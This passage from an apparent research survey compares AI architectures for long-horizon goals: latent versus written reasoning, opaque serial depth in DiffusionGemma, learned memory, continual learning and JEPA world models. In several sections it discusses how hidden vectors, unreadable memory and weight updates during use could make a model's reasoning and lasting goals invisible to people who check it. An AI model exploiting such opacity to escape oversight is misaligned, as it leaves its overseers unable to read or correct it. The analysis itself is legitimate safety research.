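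DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind has released, shows how much the figure depends on what people can read. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them at once, over as many as 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of token embeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This average can record that "cars" was almost as likely as "cats", information that an ordinary model discards once it selects a token.

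In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) put DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth at up to 608,016 operations, 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. In practice, DiffusionGemma stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which cuts the figure by about two-thirds. When they limited each vector to information about the eight most likely tokens, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, maths and science. If people can read those tokens, its opaque serial depth falls to 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. Many of the most likely tokens were guesses at the final text. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models, particularly after heavy training on outcomes.

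### Whether hidden thought does more than written thought

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that a model can need fewer steps if it keeps its reasoning in vectors instead of writing it out. The paper represents a calculation as a graph, with one node for each intermediate result and an arrow wherever one result depends on another. A chain of thought writes out the nodes one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the size of the graph. A looped transformer or a model like Coconut can work out all the nodes at one level together, so it needs only as many rounds as the graph has levels.

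A network can merge the list of 1,000 shuffles in pairs, which takes 999 operations but only ten levels. A written solution would need about a thousand steps, while a looped transformer could finish in about ten loops. But under the theorem, the looped model can grow with the size of the graph, so that it has room for a whole level at once. Each loop also takes more arithmetic than writing a token, although Xu and Sato argue that the delay is comparable because modern chips handle that kind of work efficiently.

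The class $\mathsf{TC}^k$ contains the problems that majority-gate circuits can solve when their depth grows like $(\log n)^k$, where $n$ is the input length. With about $(\log n)^k$ rounds, and vectors whose size grows with the input, latent thought can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, while written thought with as many steps can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$. Most theorists believe these two classes differ.

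A model that reasons in written text has an advantage over a deterministic latent model because it picks tokens at random. By sampling, it can estimate how many solutions some problems have, even when the latent model could not feasibly count them. Sampling could also let a planner estimate how often a plan would succeed. This advantage might disappear if designers gave the latent model a source of randomness too.

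For long-horizon goals, the depth of the graph matters more than either theorem. If an agent must see the result of each action before choosing the next, its graph has at least one level per action, and parallel work can't reduce that number. Latent thought could make each decision faster, but 200 dependent actions would still take 200 turns.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tested whether trained models use latent thought step by step by giving small transformers arithmetic problems in which each step depends on the one before. The model might start with 7, multiply by 3 and add 1 to get 22, then multiply by 4 and add 1 to get 89, which wraps round to 39 because the numbers only go up to 49. The training method, CODI, teaches the model both to write out these steps and to replace them with six latent vectors. It pulls the model's internal activity just before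 the answer towards what that activity would be after the written steps.

With two multiplications, the researchers could read the intermediate result, 22 in this example, from the latent vectors. Cutting the answer off from those vectors and the markers around them lowered accuracy to 3.8%, so the model was using them. With three multiplications, both intermediate results appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two appeared, even in problems with 31. Giving the model up to 20 latent vectors, or more layers, did not restore the missing results.

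This worked because wrapping at 50 destroys information. Multiplying any running total by 10 leaves only five possible results, so the earlier history hardly matters. On average, less than one full step follows the last multiplication that loses information. When Liang and Pan wrapped the numbers at 41, a prime, every step preserved the whole history. Accuracy dropped sharply, and they could no longer find the intermediate results.

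These were mostly three-layer networks trained by one method, and a large looped transformer might do better. Still, these networks had room for twenty hidden steps, and as with the path-star graphs, training didn't teach the models to make full use of the capacity they had.

A new plan with many dependent parts needs more serial computation than one forward pass provides. A chain of thought already supplies it, and a scaffold can add more by letting the model run programs, as tests by Koplow and colleagues showed. Moving the computation into the network would mainly save time and make the reasoning harder to read.

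### Memory beyond the context window

LeCun's 2024 slides list persistent memory, in the form of "large-scale associative memories", among the things AI is missing. An associative memory returns what it has stored under a cue similar to the query, much as a few notes of a song can bring back the rest.

Scaffolds already offer two substitutes. An agent can keep notes in files and open them when it needs them. Alternatively, the software can retrieve notes for the agent. It converts each note into a vector, compares the vectors with the current task, and adds the closest notes to the prompt. Both methods store text without changing the network.

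A learned memory stores information in numbers that change while the model runs. The simplest kind is a matrix $M$ that should give back a value $v$ when multiplied by its key $k$. When a new pair arrives, the system corrects the matrix in proportion to its error:

$$M \leftarrow M + (v - Mk)\,k^{\top}$$

For keys of length one, this update makes the matrix return exactly the right value for the newest key. It is also one step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, so such a memory is a small network that keeps training with each update.

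Suppose an agent stores the rule that customers in Norway need a separate invoice, and then the rule that customers in Sweden don't. If the two keys are similar, with a dot product of 0.6, storing the second rule also changes what the matrix returns for Norway. It now returns 0.64 times the Norwegian rule plus 0.6 times the Swedish one, which is close to an even mixture. Presenting both rules several times would separate them again, and a model can learn keys that overlap less. But unlike a file, which can grow, a memory of fixed size must eventually blend or overwrite its entries.

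*MemWM* (2026) adds a learned associative memory to a world model that would otherwise predict the next state from only the latest states and the action taken. The memory gathers information from past states into a set of slots, and the predictor receives what the memory retrieves along with the next action. Different slots come to represent different assumptions about the situation, which correspond to task stages such as approaching an object or pushing it. A written note such as "now pushing the block" could hold the same fact, but the learned memory removes the need to choose what to write down, a step where summaries often go wrong.

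The disadvantage of unreadable memory is that nobody can check its entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that readable memory adds nothing to opaque serial depth. With unreadable memory, a model can retrieve a result, work on it further and store it again any number of times, so the depth has no limit. A goal could also persist in such a memory even if nobody wrote it there.

The evidence so far favours ordinary records. The PushBench searches show that agents need reliable memory, which can be as simple as a list of past submissions. They are weaker evidence about projects where nobody knows in advance what will be worth recording.

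### Learning while in use

Sutton and Javed want more than memory, since they think an intelligent system has to keep changing its weights as it acts.

This could matter for robots. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's data science centre, describes a world model that Ying Wang developed with LeCun and two colleagues. While planning, the model responds to conditions its training didn't cover, such as a change in the lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. If it predicts that a push will move a box ten centimetres and the box moves fifteen, the difference provides a training signal within a second.

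Sutton complains that a language model in use gets no feedback on which reply was right. An agent that runs a command does receive the result. Developers could train it as it works to predict such results, much like the robot, using a few standard gradient steps. That would teach it what its actions lead to, but not which results are worth having.

Notes can replace some of this learning. If a server always rejects uploads larger than 50 megabytes, one line in a file will save the agent from having to rediscover the limit. Skills, such as riding a bicycle, are harder to write down. Even facts may not be enough. In *Computation, Not Memory*, an accurate table of the current state reduced rule violations much less than reasoning about the situation did. An agent with perfect notes could therefore still fail to become more skilled over time.

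An agent can pursue a goal that takes a person about a working week without learning during use, even if it is clumsy. Most deployed models have fixed weights, and agents built on them can finish tasks of that length. Learning during use may become necessary for goals that take years, because a fixed model's knowledge will go out of date. Developers can partly make up for this by replacing the model every few months and keeping the agent's notes.

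Continual learning would also add a new source of lasting goals, which at present have to come from training or stored text. If weights changed during use, months of pursuing one company's sales targets might leave the network with a preference for sales that deleting the agent's notes would not remove. A milder danger, as in the invoice example, is that learning one thing can damage another. Developers could restore an older copy of the weights, but the agent would lose everything it had learned since.

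### A world model that searches

LeCun's design departs further from a language model than any of these additions. A perception module turns the system's observations into a vector that represents the state of the world. A world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest cost. This cost combines a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, with guardrail objectives, which penalise unsafe states anywhere along the way. After acting, the system observes the result and plans again.

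LeCun's slides illustrate planning at several levels with a trip from an office in New York to Paris, which nobody plans entirely as a series of footsteps. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport becomes the objective at the level below, where the plan might be to take a taxi, and walking down to the street becomes the objective at the next level.

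LeCun's world model uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which converts the present and the future into vectors and predicts the future vector from the present one. It doesn't predict images because most of their detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. Without a safeguard, training could produce a model that converts everything into the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Recent versions prevent this by pushing the vectors to spread out evenly in all directions.

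The way such a system is built almost guarantees that it meets the behavioural definition of goal pursuit. If someone moves the robot, the system plans again from the new position towards the same goal. But the user normally supplies that goal, often as a picture of the desired result, so it needn't last any longer than a language model's prompt. LeCun wants the guardrails, however, to be immutable, which would make them lasting goals that the designers built in deliberately.

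### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*, and IBM reports that it has raised $1.03 billion. It has said little about products. In September, its vice president of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

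The clearest evidence so far is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), an October paper whose five authors, including LeCun, all list AMI as an affiliation. *H-JEPA* stacks several JEPAs so that one step at each level covers two steps at the level below. The top level plans a route to the goal, and the first state on that route becomes the target for the next level down. The lowest level chooses the movements.

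In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") had to find its way through a maze using camera images. A single-level planner succeeded in 18% of attempts. Success rose to 39% with two levels and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The three-level version also needed less computation for planning.

The higher levels had learned to drop detail that they couldn't predict. A probe could still read the ant's position at every level, but the pose of its legs became harder to read towards the top. Dropping this detail helps because a goal picture shows the legs in one particular pose, and a planner that tries to match everything may work on the pose when only the place matters. But the robot seems to need both the abstraction and the levels. Scoring plans in the more abstract space without dividing them into levels gave at most 31% success, and dividing them into three levels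 without the abstraction gave little more than half the success of the full method.

The method did not help on every task. A three-level version did poorly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to train the upper levels properly. In the block and cube tasks, the higher levels discarded little detail. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on video of real robots, but only offline, by comparing plans with recordings.

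World models also accumulate errors, the problem LeCun raises with language models. To predict ten steps ahead, an ordinary JEPA feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next, so errors carry over into later predictions. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced the single-level model that H-JEPA builds on, states that its planning "remains restricted to short horizons". In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) reduced the errors by predicting each future state directly from the whole series of actions leading up to it. Errors still grew the further ahead the model predicted, but considerably more slowly. Planning at several levels also helps, because the top level takes fewer, longer steps.

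Work outside AMI suggests how far the approach might go. For *RoboJEPA* (2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained world models with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given one picture of the desired result, the models planned how a real robot arm should grasp, lift and move objects. Their success improved predictably with size. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while larger ones kept it closed. The paper comes from Meta and several Canadian institutions, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) credits the work to AMI. Mahmoud Assran, one of *RoboJEPA*'s senior authors, has since joined AMI.

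*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) combines planning with imitation. One network learns both to propose actions and to predict their effects, so the search considers only plausible actions. Its success rate on long-horizon tasks was 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for earlier JEPAs, and it planned 32 times faster. LeCun describes a similar system, in which one network suggests answers and another picks the best, and says it is no longer a pure language model. The two research programmes may be converging on the same division between proposing options and choosing among them.

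The "long-horizon" tasks in these papers are much more modest than those in METR's tests. Crossing a maze or putting a cube in its place is a long task for a robot, but it isn't comparable to a week of software engineering. So AMI has shown that planning in levels can greatly improve a world model, but not that long-horizon goals require a world model.

Agents that work on computers often don't need a world model to search, because they can try actions and observe the results. A coding agent can copy a program, test three repairs on the copy and keep the best, and the computer's response will be more accurate than any prediction. A scaffold can organise this with a few lines of code. The same method fails when an action is expensive or permanent. For example, a robot can't use a copy of a kitchen to find out whether it will drop the plates, and an agent can't unsend an email. Prediction is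 most useful in these cases, whether it comes from a JEPA or from a language model reasoning in text.

### The five features compared

| Feature | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State that outlasts a pass | Necessary, but replaceable by text outside the network | GPT-4.1 mini made 1,048,575 correct moves with the state of the puzzle in its prompt |
| More serial computation | Necessary for plans that are both long and new, but replaceable by written steps and programs | Qwen 2.5 7B solved 23% of school maths problems directly and 91% in writing; the latent models of Liang and Pan rarely kept more than two intermediate results |
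| Memory beyond the context window | Necessary once the task's record outgrows the window, but replaceable by files and other records | Software that tracked progress raised GPT-4.1 mini from 3% to 72% on PushBench searches |
| Learning while in use | Helpful, and only partly replaceable by notes | Agents with fixed weights finish week-long tasks, but notes store facts better than skills |
| World model with search | Helpful, and replaceable where an agent can safely try its actions first | Three levels of planning raised success from 18% to 73% for Zhang and colleagues, while coding agents do much longer tasks without a separate world model |
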